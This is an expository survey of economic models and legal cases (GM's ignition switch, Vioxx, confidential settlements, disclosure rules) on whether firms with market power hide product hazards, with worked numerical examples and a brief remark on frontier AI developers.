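# Dominant firms that conceal product hazards, and what their record implies for frontier AI developers

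## What it means for a firm with market power to conceal a hazard

A firm conceals a product hazard when it knowingly keeps evidence of a danger from customers, regulators or the public, whether through silence, misleading presentation or deliberate delay. Several of the best-known cases involve large, established companies, including Merck (the painkiller Vioxx), Purdue Pharma (the opioid OxyContin) and General Motors (an ignition switch that could slip out of position and disable the airbags). Cases like these raise the question of whether market power makes concealment easier or more profitable.

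A company whose customers can't easily leave could be either more or less likely to hide a hazard than one whose customers can. Suppose a company sells records software to a hospital that would need a year to change suppliers, and the company's engineers find a fault that sometimes displays the wrong dose. The company risks little by telling the hospital, which will probably stay anyway. But the fault is also easier to hide, because the hospital's staff have no second system to compare with the first, and competitors that don't supply the hospital are unlikely to spot the problem. The company also has a reason to hide it, since other hospitals choosing a supplier for the next ten years might well go elsewhere if they heard.

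### How economists define and measure market power

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, without losing most of its customers. Syverson (2019), in *Macroeconomics and Market Power*, gives the textbook definition, which is that a firm has market power if it can influence the price at which it sells. A wheat farmer who asks more than the going price sells nothing, and so has no market power. The markup is price divided by marginal cost, and the Lerner index is the gap between the two as a share of the price. A pill that sells for $10 and costs $2 to make has a markup of 5 and a Lerner index of 0.8.

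How wide a gap a firm will choose depends on how its customers react to price. Syverson (2024), in *Markups and Markdowns*, sets out the standard result for a firm that maximises profit:

markup = |η| / (|η| − 1)

Here η is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the firm's sales fall when its price rises by 1 percent. A firm that would lose 5 percent of its sales charges 1.25 times marginal cost, and one that would lose 2 percent charges twice marginal cost.

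Researchers can seldom observe marginal cost, so they estimate it or rely on indirect signs. Even an accurate markup can mislead because, as Syverson points out, a firm with large fixed costs has to sell above marginal cost to recover them. A drug company with high research costs and pills that are cheap to make could have a very high markup and little or no profit.

Market share is the easiest sign of market power to collect because it requires only sales figures. Economists use market shares to compute the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A market with five equal firms has an HHI of 5 × 20², or 2,000. US antitrust agencies consider a market with an HHI above 1,800 highly concentrated. The Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines* explains that, under those guidelines, officials can establish that a firm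 is dominant from its power to raise price or reduce quality, or simply from a share of at least 30 percent.

Whether a high share means market power depends on how the firm got it. In the Cournot model, where firms sell an identical good and compete by choosing how much to produce, a firm's share equals its Lerner index multiplied by the elasticity of market demand, so bigger firms have higher margins. Syverson's 2019 essay contrasts this with a model by Melitz and Ottaviano, in which firms with different costs sell different varieties of a product. When buyers become more willing to switch between varieties, high-cost firms close, low-cost firms take larger shares, and the average margin falls. In that case, stronger competition has raised concentration. Syverson concludes that no one can say in general whether higher concentration means more market power or less. Basu (2019), in *Are Price-Cost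 Markups Rising in the United States?*, is equally cautious about inferring market power from concentration. Firms can also have market power without high shares, in markets of many tiny firms that each have loyal customers.

A firm can therefore be large, or have a large share of sales, without having much market power, and a small firm can have a lot. A supermarket chain may have enormous sales and thin margins, while the only pharmacy in a remote town can charge more or less what it likes. Writers on dangerous products often rely on share. Hua and Spier (2020), in *Product safety, contracts, and liability*, observe that many such products come from imperfectly competitive markets. They cite Polaris and Honda's combined share of at least 60 percent of all-terrain vehicle sales, Marlboro's 41 percent share of cigarettes, and Vioxx's large share. Those figures make market power likely but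 don't measure it. A patent also makes market power more likely, because it lets the owner bar copies, the closest substitutes, but a patented painkiller still competes with other painkillers. The term "dominant incumbent" is best kept for an established firm with lasting market power in the product concerned, whatever its size.

Switching costs are the source of market power closest to the hospital example. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) explains that they arise when a buyer has made an investment specific to one seller, such as learning a software package or opening a bank account, and would have to repeat it for another. After the first purchase, the seller has power over the buyer that it lacked before. Firms know this and compete for new customers with introductory bargains. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer) notes that this competition can be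 even fiercer than the ordinary kind. But it protects buyers only on matters they can judge in advance, which excludes a hazard that comes to light three years later.

### Four kinds of conduct that pass for concealment

People use "cover-up" for at least four different things, and each needs its own proof.

The plainest form of concealment is hiding known evidence, as when staff understand a test result or an accident report and keep it from people who ought to have it. To prove this, an investigator needs documents or testimony that show who had the evidence and by what date, and some sign that they understood it. General Motors admitted to this kind of concealment in 2015. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*, its staff knew of the link between the ignition switch and the airbags for about 20 months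 before telling the regulator, though they were required to report it within five days.

A firm can also present evidence misleadingly, for example by leaving the worst trial out of a report whose figures are all true. To prove this, an investigator must compare what the firm told people with what it had in its files at the time, and show that the missing evidence would have changed a reasonable reader's mind. Because the misleading text is usually public, such cases can be easier to prove than pure silence once somebody obtains the files.

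Choosing not to investigate is harder to prove, because there is no damning result to find. American courts address it through the doctrine of willful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (text on FindLaw), a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate action to avoid learning it. Carelessness and recklessness are not enough. An investigator would have to find evidence of both the suspicion, such as an email proposing a study, and the decision to stop the study.

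Under US civil product-safety law, a firm can break the reporting rules "knowingly" even if nobody there actually knew of the hazard. Under the rules of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019), the agency deems a firm to know whatever it would have learned by looking into complaints with due care. The statutory definition of "knowing", which the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2013) restates, covers both actual and presumed knowledge.

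The last case is a firm's failure to connect facts that different employees hold. An engineer knows that a switch slips, a lawyer knows that some airbags did not open, and neither has told the other. To prove this failure, an investigator has to trace who knew what and when, and show that no one put the facts together. The Commission does not need this proof, because it treats a firm as having received information once that information reaches any employee who could reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance.

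Observers of the same events can disagree about whether a firm concealed a hazard or was ignorant of it. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), Anton Valukas, the lawyer General Motors had asked to investigate its recall delay, testified that staff failed to use information in the company's own databases. AP summarized his report as blaming ignorance and bureaucracy for the delay and finding no deliberate cover-up. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014) called the report "what amounts to a corporate defense against criminal charges". GM's later admission covers only the end of the roughly decade-long delay, so the company may have been ignorant of the hazard in the early years and hidden it in the later ones.

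Strictly speaking, a firm conceals a hazard only if people in it knew about the hazard or deliberately avoided finding out. A firm may also stay silent because different departments held different facts and nobody put them together. This is probably more common in large firms, which have more departments. Anyone who counts such failures as concealment will therefore tend to blame market power for an effect of size.

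### Ability, payoff and the people who could expose a hazard

Whether a firm hides a hazard it knows about is likely to depend on its ability and its incentive to do so. Its ability is how likely it is to keep the hazard hidden, given who else could find or reveal it. Its incentive is how much it expects to gain by hiding the hazard rather than disclosing it. Market power could raise one and lower the other, so it helps to consider them separately.

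Syverson's markup formula allows a rough estimate of what a firm gains by concealing a hazard. Two hypothetical firms each sell a million units a year at $100. The first has customers who leave readily (an elasticity of 5) and earns $20 on each unit. The second has customers who leave reluctantly (an elasticity of 2) and earns $50. Each discovers a minor hazard that would make the product worth $1 less to every buyer who heard of it, so disclosure would act like a 1 percent price rise. The first firm would lose 50,000 sales at $20 profit each, and the second would lose 20,000 at $50 each. Disclosure would therefore cost either firm $1 million, because the second firm's higher profit per sale offsets its smaller loss of customers.

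If a hazard is so grave that nobody would buy the product after hearing about it, the first firm stands to lose $20 million a year and the second $50 million. By this arithmetic, market power increases the temptation to hide large dangers but doesn't affect the temptation to hide small ones. These figures leave out fines, lawsuits, rivals' responses and the damage to a firm that is later caught, any of which could change the ranking. They also depend on volume, since a firm with twice the sales has twice as much to protect, with or without market power.

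A firm's ability to conceal a hazard depends on whether other people expose it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. No single group exposed more than 20 percent of them. In an earlier working paper of the same title (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), employees exposed the most, at 19 percent, followed by industry regulators at 16, the media and auditors at 14 each, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission at 6. These were financial frauds at large firms, and all were eventually exposed, so the figures cannot establish who finds dangerous products or whether market power matters. They do suggest that several other groups could still expose a firm that has silenced one.

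Rivals are an obvious group that might expose a product hazard. They have the laboratories, and if the hazard is brand-specific (a danger in one firm's product only), they have a motive, since exposure sends customers their way. But a firm with market power often has few close rivals. If the hazard is shared, meaning that buyers attribute it to the whole product class, the news would hurt rivals too, so having more of them may not help at all.

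Employees see the evidence early. Dyck and colleagues found that employees who spoke out tended to end up worse off, except where they could bring a *qui tam* suit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money recovered. A specialist with few other possible employers risks more, because the firm has more power over them. Syverson treats this power over workers separately from power over customers. Its sign is a "markdown", a wage below the value of what the worker adds. A firm can have either kind of power without the other, though one of only two companies in a narrow field might easily have both.

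Regulators can demand documents, but they also rely on what firms tell them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires a manufacturer to report immediately when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product is dangerously defective, even if it isn't certain. Regulators can watch a handful of firms more easily than several hundred. But an official considering withdrawing a product with no good substitute must weigh the harm to people who need it, and a firm with high margins can pay lawyers to resist for years.

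Outside researchers need the product, and often the maker's data, to study a hazard. Large sales help them, because a rare injury shows up sooner among ten million users than among ten thousand. Near-total dominance makes their work harder, because it leaves few users of other brands for comparison.

Injured customers and their lawyers can get a firm's internal files through the courts. In the General Motors case, an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart and found that someone had changed the part. A firm with enough money can try to settle such claims privately, and a big firm in a competitive market may have enough too.

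The question applies to AI because a few companies build the most capable models, and outsiders learn much of what they know about the dangers of these models from the developers' own tests. Businesses that have built their work around one model may face switching costs of the kind Klemperer describes. The small number of developers does not by itself establish market power. A high markup would not quite establish it either, since training a model costs a lot and answering one more query costs very little.

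### What each kind of evidence can show

*Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) starts from a traditional model in which a monopolist and a competitive industry choose the same level of safety. That result depends on buyers being able to see how safe the product is. If they cannot, and the firm bears no liability for injuries, it will spend nothing on safety, and sensible buyers will expect this. Hua and Spier find that market power does affect safety, but their benchmark also assumes that buyers see the risk, so the firm has nothing to hide. Models of concealment have to drop that assumption, and no model can show how often real firms hide hazards.

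Court records and official investigations are the best source on what particular people knew and when, but they cover only the cases that came out. If market power helps firms keep secrets, the most successful secrets are missing from the record, and the known cases understate the effect. The famous cases may also share features that had nothing to do with the concealment, so it helps to compare them with small firms that hid hazards and large firms that disclosed them.

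Statistical studies cover many firms at once but use cruder measures. Researchers can count recalls (withdrawals or free repairs of products already sold), but a firm with few recalls may have safe products or may be good at hiding hazards. Many studies also use concentration as a proxy for market power, which has the problem that Syverson describes. Laboratory experiments give the cleanest test of cause and effect, because the researcher can change the number of competing sellers and hold everything else fixed. But the participants play for small sums of money, and no one's safety is at risk. The record of AI developers is the most directly relevant to AI, but it is short, and the developers wrote much of it.

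## Economic models of when a firm hides a hazard

### Why silence can give a firm away

A firm may gain nothing by hiding a hazard, even if it has no competitors. Buyers read silence as bad news, so every seller except the one with the worst product does better by disclosing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, set out this argument, which economists call unravelling.

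Suppose a company sells a heater that is equally likely to be safe, slightly risky or dangerous. Buyers would pay $100 for a heater they knew to be safe, $70 for a slightly risky one and $40 for a dangerous one. The company has tested the heater and can prove the result at no cost. It can't lie, but it can stay silent, and buyers know it has the result.

If buyers expected the company to stay silent whatever its test had found, they would pay the average, $70. A company with a safe heater would then publish its result and charge $100. Buyers who saw no result would realise that the heater was not safe and would offer $55, the average of $70 and $40. A company with a slightly risky heater would then publish too, because it could charge $70. Buyers would now take silence to mean that the heater was dangerous and would offer $40, the same price they would have paid if the company had told them.

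In Milgrom's proof, the company can always get what its heater is worth by proving its result, so it never accepts less. Buyers judge correctly on average, so the average price equals the average worth. Since no type of heater sells for less than its worth, none can sell for more.

Grossman was mainly interested in a seller without rivals, because buyers know least about new products and a new product often has only one maker. His example is a monopolist selling boxes of apples. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. Under his assumptions, market power doesn't help a firm hide anything. But the argument holds only if buyers know that the firm has evidence, suspect a danger, and can check what the firm tells them. With hazards, any of these conditions can fail.

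### Where the argument fails for hazards

Buyers often can't tell whether a firm is hiding a test result or has none. Suppose that half of all heater companies never ran the test. Companies with safe or slightly risky results still publish them. The silent companies are then the untested ones, whose heaters are worth $70 on average, and those that know their heaters are dangerous. Buyers who work out the proportions offer $62.50. A company with a dangerous heater gets $22.50 more than it would by disclosing, and an honest, untested company gets $7.50 less than its heater is worth on average.

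Some buyers never suspect a danger, so they infer nothing from a company's silence. Suppose that 80 of every 100 buyers are unsuspecting and would pay $100 for any heater sold without a warning. A company with a slightly risky heater can stay silent and earn $8,000 from those 80, or disclose the risk and earn $7,000 by selling to all 100 at $70 each, so it stays silent. If only 60 buyers were unsuspecting, silence would bring in $6,000, and the company would disclose.

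Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, found that a monopolist is less likely to disclose a possible hazard when a larger share of its customers are unaware of it. In their model, better-targeted advertising leads to more disclosure because the firm can inform its wary customers without alerting the rest. Daughety and Reinganum, in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, modeled a firm that can disclose its product's safety only by paying an outsider to verify it. When a few customers assume that every product is safe, even the firm with the safer product has less reason to pay.

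A claim may also be impossible to check. Grossman limits his argument to facts that anyone can verify easily after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best in the world can't be verified this way, and "this drug does not damage the heart" is closer to that kind of claim. Grossman shows that a full warranty can substitute for proof when buyers can at least see the product break down. Warranties work badly for injuries because most cover only repair or replacement, as Daughety and Reinganum note, and because a customer who has a heart attack may be unable to show what caused it.

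Milgrom concedes that his result depends on buyers being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which is probably the hardest claim to check. He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's test results. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer isn't fooled on average, but only because he knows how many results there are, whereas a doctor reading two published trials of a drug may not know that the company ran five.

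### A rule for when hiding pays

When buyers can't infer a hazard from a firm's silence, the firm can compare the cost of disclosing with the risk of getting caught. Let C be what the firm loses by disclosing: the profit on lost sales plus the cost of repairing or recalling products already sold. Let p be the probability that somebody exposes the hazard if the firm hides it. In that case the firm still loses C, plus a penalty F for having hidden the hazard, made up of fines, extra damages and lost trust.

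A firm that discloses pays C for certain. A firm that hides the hazard pays C + F with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its average cost is p(C + F). Hiding is cheaper when C > p(C + F), which rearranges to

C > pF / (1 − p)

Disclosing a hazard costs a firm C. If the firm hides the hazard, it is exposed with probability p and then pays C plus a penalty F. Its ability to conceal is 1 − p, and its payoff from concealment is (1 − p)C − pF. If p is 0.2 and F is $400 million, the firm hides any hazard that would cost more than $100 million to disclose. Doubling the penalty raises that threshold to $200 million. Doubling the chance of exposure raises it to about $267 million, so it deters concealment more here. The number of competing firms can change C, p or both.

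The rule leaves out several factors. Two of them favour early disclosure: C usually grows with delay, because the firm goes on selling products that it may have to recall, and some injured customers will win compensation even if nobody exposes the hazard. Another favours hiding, because the person who decides may not bear the penalty. A manager who expects to retire in two years may consider only the chance of exposure before then. Injuries count only to the extent that the firm pays for them.

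### How a duty to disclose can discourage research

An obvious remedy is to require firms to disclose what they know. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that this requirement also affects how much firms choose to learn. In their model, each firm is a monopolist in its own market, does not know how harmful its product is, and can pay to find out. They first assume that firms aren't liable for injuries.

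Without a duty to disclose, a firm has two reasons to study its product. It can publish good results and withhold bad ones, and buyers suspect any silent firm of hiding something. With a duty, the firm must publish bad results too, and buyers take silence as a sign that it has done no study. A study is therefore worth less to the firm, and fewer firms carry one out.

Polinsky and Shavell give two numerical examples, measuring social welfare as customers' gains from the product minus injuries and the costs of production and research. Studying the product costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the other half. Each product does either moderate or serious harm.

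In the first example, 20 percent of products do serious harm. A study is worth 0.22 to a firm under a duty to disclose and 0.53 without one. Firms with cheap studies carry them out either way, so the duty only gives buyers more information, which raises welfare from 0.70 to 0.79. When 75 percent of products do serious harm, a study is worth 0.175 under a duty and 0.218 without one. The cheap studies cost 0.2, so the duty stops all research and lowers welfare from 0.163 to 0.15.

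Mandatory disclosure is therefore better whenever the same firms would study their products with or without it. It can do worse only if it deters some firms from doing worthwhile studies. Even then, the extra studies that firms do without a duty to disclose only help customers find the safer products, because a firm that discovers a danger keeps quiet about it. The model also assumes that the government can't order firms to do studies, because it doesn't know what the studies cost. Where regulators require tests, as they do before approving a drug, a duty to publish can discourage less research.

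The argument no longer holds if firms pay for all the harm their products do, whether or not they were careless. Buyers who expect full compensation don't care about the risk, so disclosure doesn't reduce the firm's sales. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect. If customers can reduce the danger by using the product carefully, the firm wants to warn them to avoid paying for their injuries. In practice customers seldom recover everything they lose, partly because they struggle to prove what injured them.

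### How confidential settlements affect safety

When an injured customer sues, the firm can offer money in return for silence. Other victims then can't learn about the case or share its evidence, which lowers p. In *Secrecy and Safety*, Daughety and Reinganum model a firm without competitors that sells a product over two periods. At first neither the firm nor its customers know how safe the design is. Only the firm can add up the complaints as they come in, and it then decides whether to keep the design or pay for a new one of unknown safety.

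The firm keeps its design as long as the risk of injury is no higher than

r + t / (N × L)

Here r is the average risk of a new design, t is the cost of replacing the old one, N is the number of customers, and L is the average loss from an injury. L is the harm plus the legal costs of settling, which arise only when the victim has enough evidence to make a case. Secrecy leaves fewer victims with enough evidence, so L falls and the firm keeps more dangerous designs.

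Suppose an injury does $100 of harm, settling a case costs the two sides $50 in total, and a new design costs $10 per customer and has an average injury risk of 10 percent. If settlements are open and 60 percent of victims can make a case, L is $130 and the firm keeps any design with a risk of up to 17.7 percent. If settlements are secret and only 20 percent can make a case, L is $110 and the limit rises to 19.1 percent. The difference is small because wary buyers deduct their uncompensated losses from what they will pay, so the firm bears the cost of the harm either way. The difference could be much larger if buyers suspected nothing. Buyers do not deduct bystanders' losses, so when a product also injures other people, the firm replaces its designs too seldom whether settlements are open or secret.

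Daughety and Reinganum also find that secrecy lowers the average safety of products sold, even if it doesn't weaken victims' cases. Buyers who can't see how safe a product is judge it by its price. They buy less at high prices, to guard against a firm that charges a lot for a bad product, and so the safest products lose the most sales. The measure of average safety amounts to the number of units that customers use without injury, so some of the fall comes from lost sales, with no increase in injuries.

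Buyers' wariness gives the firm a reason to prefer openness. Before it knows how safe its product is, the firm can hire an auditor to guarantee that it will keep no settlements secret. The guarantee wins buyers' trust, but the firm then pays more victims and replaces designs more often. If secrecy doesn't weaken victims' cases, the firm would always pay something for the audit. The more secrecy weakens those cases, the less the firm would pay, and at some point it may refuse even a free audit. Legal limits on damages make openness more attractive because they leave buyers with more of the loss, which makes buyers warier.

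Daughety and Reinganum cite the precedent of General Electric, which hired accountants to confirm that it was keeping a promise about the price of turbine generators. They know of few firms, if any, that have made such a commitment about injuries, and they suggest that most customers were only beginning to notice secret settlements. Forbidding courts to seal settlements would not end secret settlements as long as judges still enforced private confidentiality agreements.

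### When announcing investigations encourages concealment

Regulators face a similar choice about what to publish. The US car-safety regulator announces its investigations when they begin. The British regulator told Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang (*Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects*, 2020) that it makes no announcement unless it finds a defect, because it expects carmakers to cooperate more if it doesn't publicise false alarms.

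In their model, a carmaker receives a sign of a possible defect, such as a run of warranty claims, and must by law report it. If the carmaker reports it, the regulator decides whether to investigate at once. If not, customers' complaints may prompt an investigation later, which is more likely the more harm the defect does. An investigation that confirms the defect leads to a recall of every car sold so far. It may also reveal that the carmaker hid the evidence, in which case the carmaker also pays a penalty.

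When a defect would do little harm, the carmaker reports it, because the regulator wouldn't investigate and reporting avoids any risk of a penalty. Under both policies, it hides defects that probably exist and would do moderate harm, because it has a good chance of getting away with it. Its choice depends on the policy when the harm would be greater but it isn't sure there is a defect. In the United States, an announced investigation drives buyers away even if it later clears the car, so hiding a doubtful suspicion can be cheaper than reporting it. In Britain, a suspicion that proves wrong costs the carmaker nothing, whether it reported or not.

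Cho and colleagues based their figures on Toyota's recalls for unintended acceleration in 2009 and 2010. With those figures, a carmaker under the British policy hides defects that would do up to $112 of harm per car. Under the American policy the limit is $152 when the carmaker's evidence is fairly reliable, and in some cases as high as $227. The estimated harm from Toyota's defect was $125 per defective car, so only the American policy encourages concealing it. Part of the gap between the policies comes from an assumption that buyers treat an announced investigation as proof of a defect. If buyers judged the odds correctly, the $227 limit would fall to $165, still well above the British one.

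According to the paper, recent scandals have come to light in the United States and not in Britain, but this is weak support for the model because successful cover-ups remain unknown.

They recommend a hybrid policy, in which the regulator investigates confidentially when the possible harm is great and announces its other investigations. With the Toyota figures, the dividing line would be $112 per car. This would remove the extra incentive to hide the worst defects, but people would keep buying the cars without a warning during a confidential investigation, and a typical American investigation lasts about a year. The calculations that favour confidentiality also count carmakers' profits as part of social welfare. If only injuries counted, the American policy would do slightly better over much of the range.

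Other proposals would keep more of the warning. The regulator could announce an investigation only after a preliminary check, or publish a colour code showing how likely the defect is. It could also put more staff on the most dangerous cases, so that buyers stay away for less time. Cho and colleagues cite a 2010 press report that the US defects office had 57 employees to deal with about 35,000 complaints a year.

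## Economic models of how market power changes the choice

### When buyers can see the risk

Most of the models described so far involve one firm deciding alone. In the traditional model that Daughety and Reinganum start from, rivals do not affect product safety, because buyers see the risk and subtract the average harm from what they are willing to pay.

Suppose a guard on a power saw costs $3 to fit and prevents $5 of harm on average. Buyers will pay $5 more for a saw with the guard, so the maker gains $2 on each one, whether it is a monopolist or has 50 competitors. Any maker will keep adding safety features until the next dollar spent would prevent less than a dollar of harm. A monopolist sells fewer saws at a higher price, but each saw is as safe as one sold in a competitive market. Making the firm pay for injuries doesn't change this, because the firm then pays for the harm directly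 instead of through a lower price.

The result fails if buyers can't see the risk, and it can fail even if they can. If safety is mainly a one-off design cost, each firm in a crowded market has fewer sales to spread that cost over, so it spends less on safety. If the products are close substitutes, a safer design also takes sales from rivals, which gives each firm a reason to spend more. The number of competitors can therefore affect how dangerous products are even when their makers are honest about the risks.

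### How profit margins affect the decision to hide

Under the rule derived in the previous section, a firm hides a hazard if the cost of disclosing it, C, is more than pF / (1 − p), where p is the chance of exposure and F is the extra penalty for having hidden it.

A hypothetical firm sells one million units a year and discovers a fault. Disclosure would cut its sales by 20 percent for two years, a loss of 400,000 units, and repairs to the units already sold would cost $100 million. If the firm hides the fault, there is a 30 percent chance of exposure, which would bring an extra penalty of $900 million. The threshold, the total cost of disclosure above which hiding the fault has the lower expected cost, is 0.3 × $900 million / 0.7, or about $386 million.

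If the firm earns $1,000 on each unit, the lost sales from disclosing cost $400 million and C is $500 million. Hiding the fault costs 0.3 × (500 + 900), or $420 million on average, so the firm hides it. If the firm earns only $100 on each unit, the lost sales cost $40 million and C is $140 million. Hiding the fault would cost $312 million on average, so the firm discloses it. The firm does better by hiding the fault when it earns more than about $714 on each unit.

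This comparison assumes that the two firms differ only in their margins, but a firm with market power may also have customers who find it hard to leave. If disclosure cut the high-margin firm's sales by 14 percent instead of 20, C would fall to $380 million and the firm would disclose. It would also disclose if the chance of exposure were 36 percent instead of 30. So small differences in how easily customers can leave or how likely exposure is can outweigh a tenfold difference in margin.

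The comparison also assumes a fixed penalty. Suppose instead that F is always k times C. The firm then hides the fault if C > pkC / (1 − p). C cancels out, leaving

k < (1 − p) / p

With p at 0.3, a firm hides the fault whenever the penalty is less than about 2.33 times the cost of disclosure. Both firms hide it at a penalty of 1.8 times that cost and disclose it at three times, so the margin no longer matters. A fine with a legal maximum is closer to the fixed penalty in the first version. Lost trust is closer to a proportional penalty, since each customer who leaves costs a high-margin firm more.

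### Misleading buyers about a shared hazard

In the example above, a firm's decision affects only its own sales. But when a whole class of products shares a hazard, one seller's reassurances also help its rivals. Glaeser and Ujhelyi (2009), in *Regulating Misinformation*, model firms that spend money to make buyers underestimate a product's harm to health. They had cigarettes, patent medicines and fast food in mind.

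In their model, n identical firms sell the same product and compete by choosing how much to sell. Each unit costs nothing to produce. Every user suffers the same harm, but some enjoy the product more than others. If the size of the market and the range of tastes are both 1 and the harm is 0.4, the keenest buyer's true net benefit is 0.6. Before choosing their output, the firms decide how much to spend on misleading buyers. Buyers underestimate the harm by e, the square root of the firms' total spending on misleading them.

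Before deducting this spending, each firm earns

(0.6 + e)² / (n + 1)²

A slightly larger error therefore raises each firm's earnings at a rate of 2(0.6 + e) / (n + 1)². Because the error is the square root of total spending, a little more spending raises the error at a rate of 1 / (2e). Each firm spends until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar:

[2(0.6 + e) / (n + 1)²] × [1 / (2e)] = 1

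This rearranges to 0.6 + e = e(n + 1)², and then to

e = 0.6 / (n(n + 2))

Customers underestimate the product's harm by 0.2 when there is one firm, by 0.075 when there are two and by 0.025 when there are four. The monopolist spends 0.04 on misleading its customers, who then believe the product does half the harm it really does, and its earnings rise from 0.09 to 0.16.

Adding firms reduces the error for two reasons. Competition leaves less profit to be made from misled buyers, and each firm spends less on misleading messages because it keeps only part of the benefit. With these numbers, the second reason accounts for most of the drop. If two firms agreed on how much to spend together but still competed for sales, the error would be about 0.17, close to the monopolist's 0.2. With four firms, the error would be about 0.11, more than four times what they would produce separately. An industry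 with a few firms could therefore mislead buyers almost as much as a monopolist if a trade association paid for the messages.

The model covers paid campaigns. Keeping quiet costs nothing, so four firms could each stay silent about a shared hazard as easily as one. Glaeser and Ujhelyi assume that nobody exposes or punishes the firms, and that buyers believe what they hear. They offer no data, but suggest the model may explain why people think chain restaurants mislead customers more than ordinary restaurants do.

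The result reverses when claims are brand-specific, meaning that each firm's spending improves buyers' opinion of its own product only. In Glaeser and Ujhelyi's extension, one firm chooses its spending first, a second firm responds, and everyone buys from whichever firm has misled them more. The second firm would slightly outspend the first whenever that was profitable, so the first firm spends until no profit is left. With the same numbers, that happens when (0.6 + e)² / 4 = e², which gives an error of 0.6, three times the monopolist's. Buyers then believe that a harmful product is good for them. The second firm stays out, but the threat of competition has made the deception worse. A small legal limit on misleading claims would both help customers and raise the surviving firm's profit.

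### When profitable firms behave better

*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer, 2004) gives a more general reason why competition might encourage concealment. Shleifer assumes that business owners value decent conduct but will pay less for it as their incomes fall. If one shoe factory hires children, its costs fall and it can cut its price. The other factories' profits then shrink, and their owners either hire children too or risk going out of business.

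Of Shleifer's five examples, earnings manipulation is closest to concealment. During the technology bubble, a company that exaggerated its earnings growth could raise money more cheaply and buy other firms with its overvalued shares. A company that reported honestly might run short of money or become a takeover target itself. Shleifer argues that competitive pressure contributed to these practices, which commentators had blamed on greed and falling ethical standards.

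The same reasoning applies to hazards if hiding them saves money. A firm that pays for a recall while its rivals hide the same fault has higher costs than they do, and with thin margins it may not survive. Shleifer gives the example of Nike, which earns extra profit from its name and can therefore afford to respond to protests about child labour. But a firm that can afford a recall may still decide against one, because hiding a hazard also protects sales, and each sale is worth more to a firm with a high margin.

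Shleifer supports his claim with examples rather than statistics and limits it to the short run. He expects competition to improve conduct eventually, because it makes societies richer, and richer societies are more willing to pay for ethical behaviour and the enforcement of rules. He is less hopeful that customers will punish misconduct, since most people want cheaper shoes and don't care who makes them.

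Profit may also give a firm a reason to behave well that doesn't depend on its owner's conscience. *Competition and Confidentiality* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2004) traces this argument to Klein and Leffler (1981). When buyers can see a product's price but not its quality, a firm will supply good quality only if the price includes a large enough premium, because a firm that sells at cost has no profit to lose when customers leave, while a firm with a high margin has a lot to lose. In a monopoly model by Ganuza, Gomez and Robles, which Daughety and Reinganum describe in their survey, customers stop buying after an accident for just long enough to make it unprofitable for the firm to cut corners on safety.

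In the numerical example, F would include the profit lost when buyers stop trusting the firm. Suppose the high-margin firm's $900 million penalty consists of $300 million in fines and $600 million in profit on 600,000 lost sales. It still hides the fault. If it lost twice as many sales after a cover-up, the penalty would rise to $1.5 billion and the threshold to $643 million, and the firm would disclose. The low-margin firm would lose only $120 million in profit on the same 1.2 million sales.

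Customers can leave, however, only if they have an alternative. A patient who needs the only drug of its kind may keep buying it even if the company has lied about it. Market power raises the profit a firm loses with each lost sale, but it may also reduce the number of sales lost. The reputation argument is therefore strongest for a firm whose high margin comes from a trusted brand, and weakest for one whose customers have no alternative.

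### Whether one seller discloses more than two

Levin, Peck and Ye (2005), in *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, found that one seller discloses more than two competing sellers do. Their model has two products that differ in flavour or style as well as in quality. Consumers differ in which product they lean towards, but all prefer better quality. Each product's quality is a random number between 0 and 1 that only its maker knows. The maker can stay silent or pay a fixed cost to prove the quality, but it can't lie.

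If each product has its own maker, a firm discloses only when its quality is above a threshold that depends on the cost of disclosing, d:

(√(25 + 216d) − 5) / 3

If one company makes both products, it discloses the better one when its quality is above

4√(1 + 2d) − 4

The single owner also discloses its other product if that one is good enough. When d is 0.1, a fifth of what each separate firm would earn if neither disclosed, the first threshold is about 0.61 and the second about 0.38. Two separate firms would then disclose an average of about 0.8 products between them, and the single owner about 1.1. If disclosing costs nothing, everyone discloses everything, which is the unravelling result.

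A single owner of both products proves quality more often than separate firms do because it gains more when buyers learn that a product is good. A separate firm can raise its price by only a third of the improvement in buyers' opinion, partly because its rival cuts its own price in response. A single owner can raise the price of the better product by three quarters of the improvement. It can also raise the price of the other product by a quarter of the improvement, because the customers who still choose that product are those who like it more. In the published version, Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) treat the single owner as a cartel but note that it could equally be a monopoly or a joint venture.

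This result is about proving good quality. Disclosing a hazard is different because it can drive consumers out of the market, whereas every consumer in the model buys one of the two products whatever they learn. The model also treats the cost of disclosure as a payment for tests or certificates, not a loss of sales. Levin and colleagues note that this cost could instead represent the money a firm loses when it alerts naive customers, which is closer to the case of a hazard.

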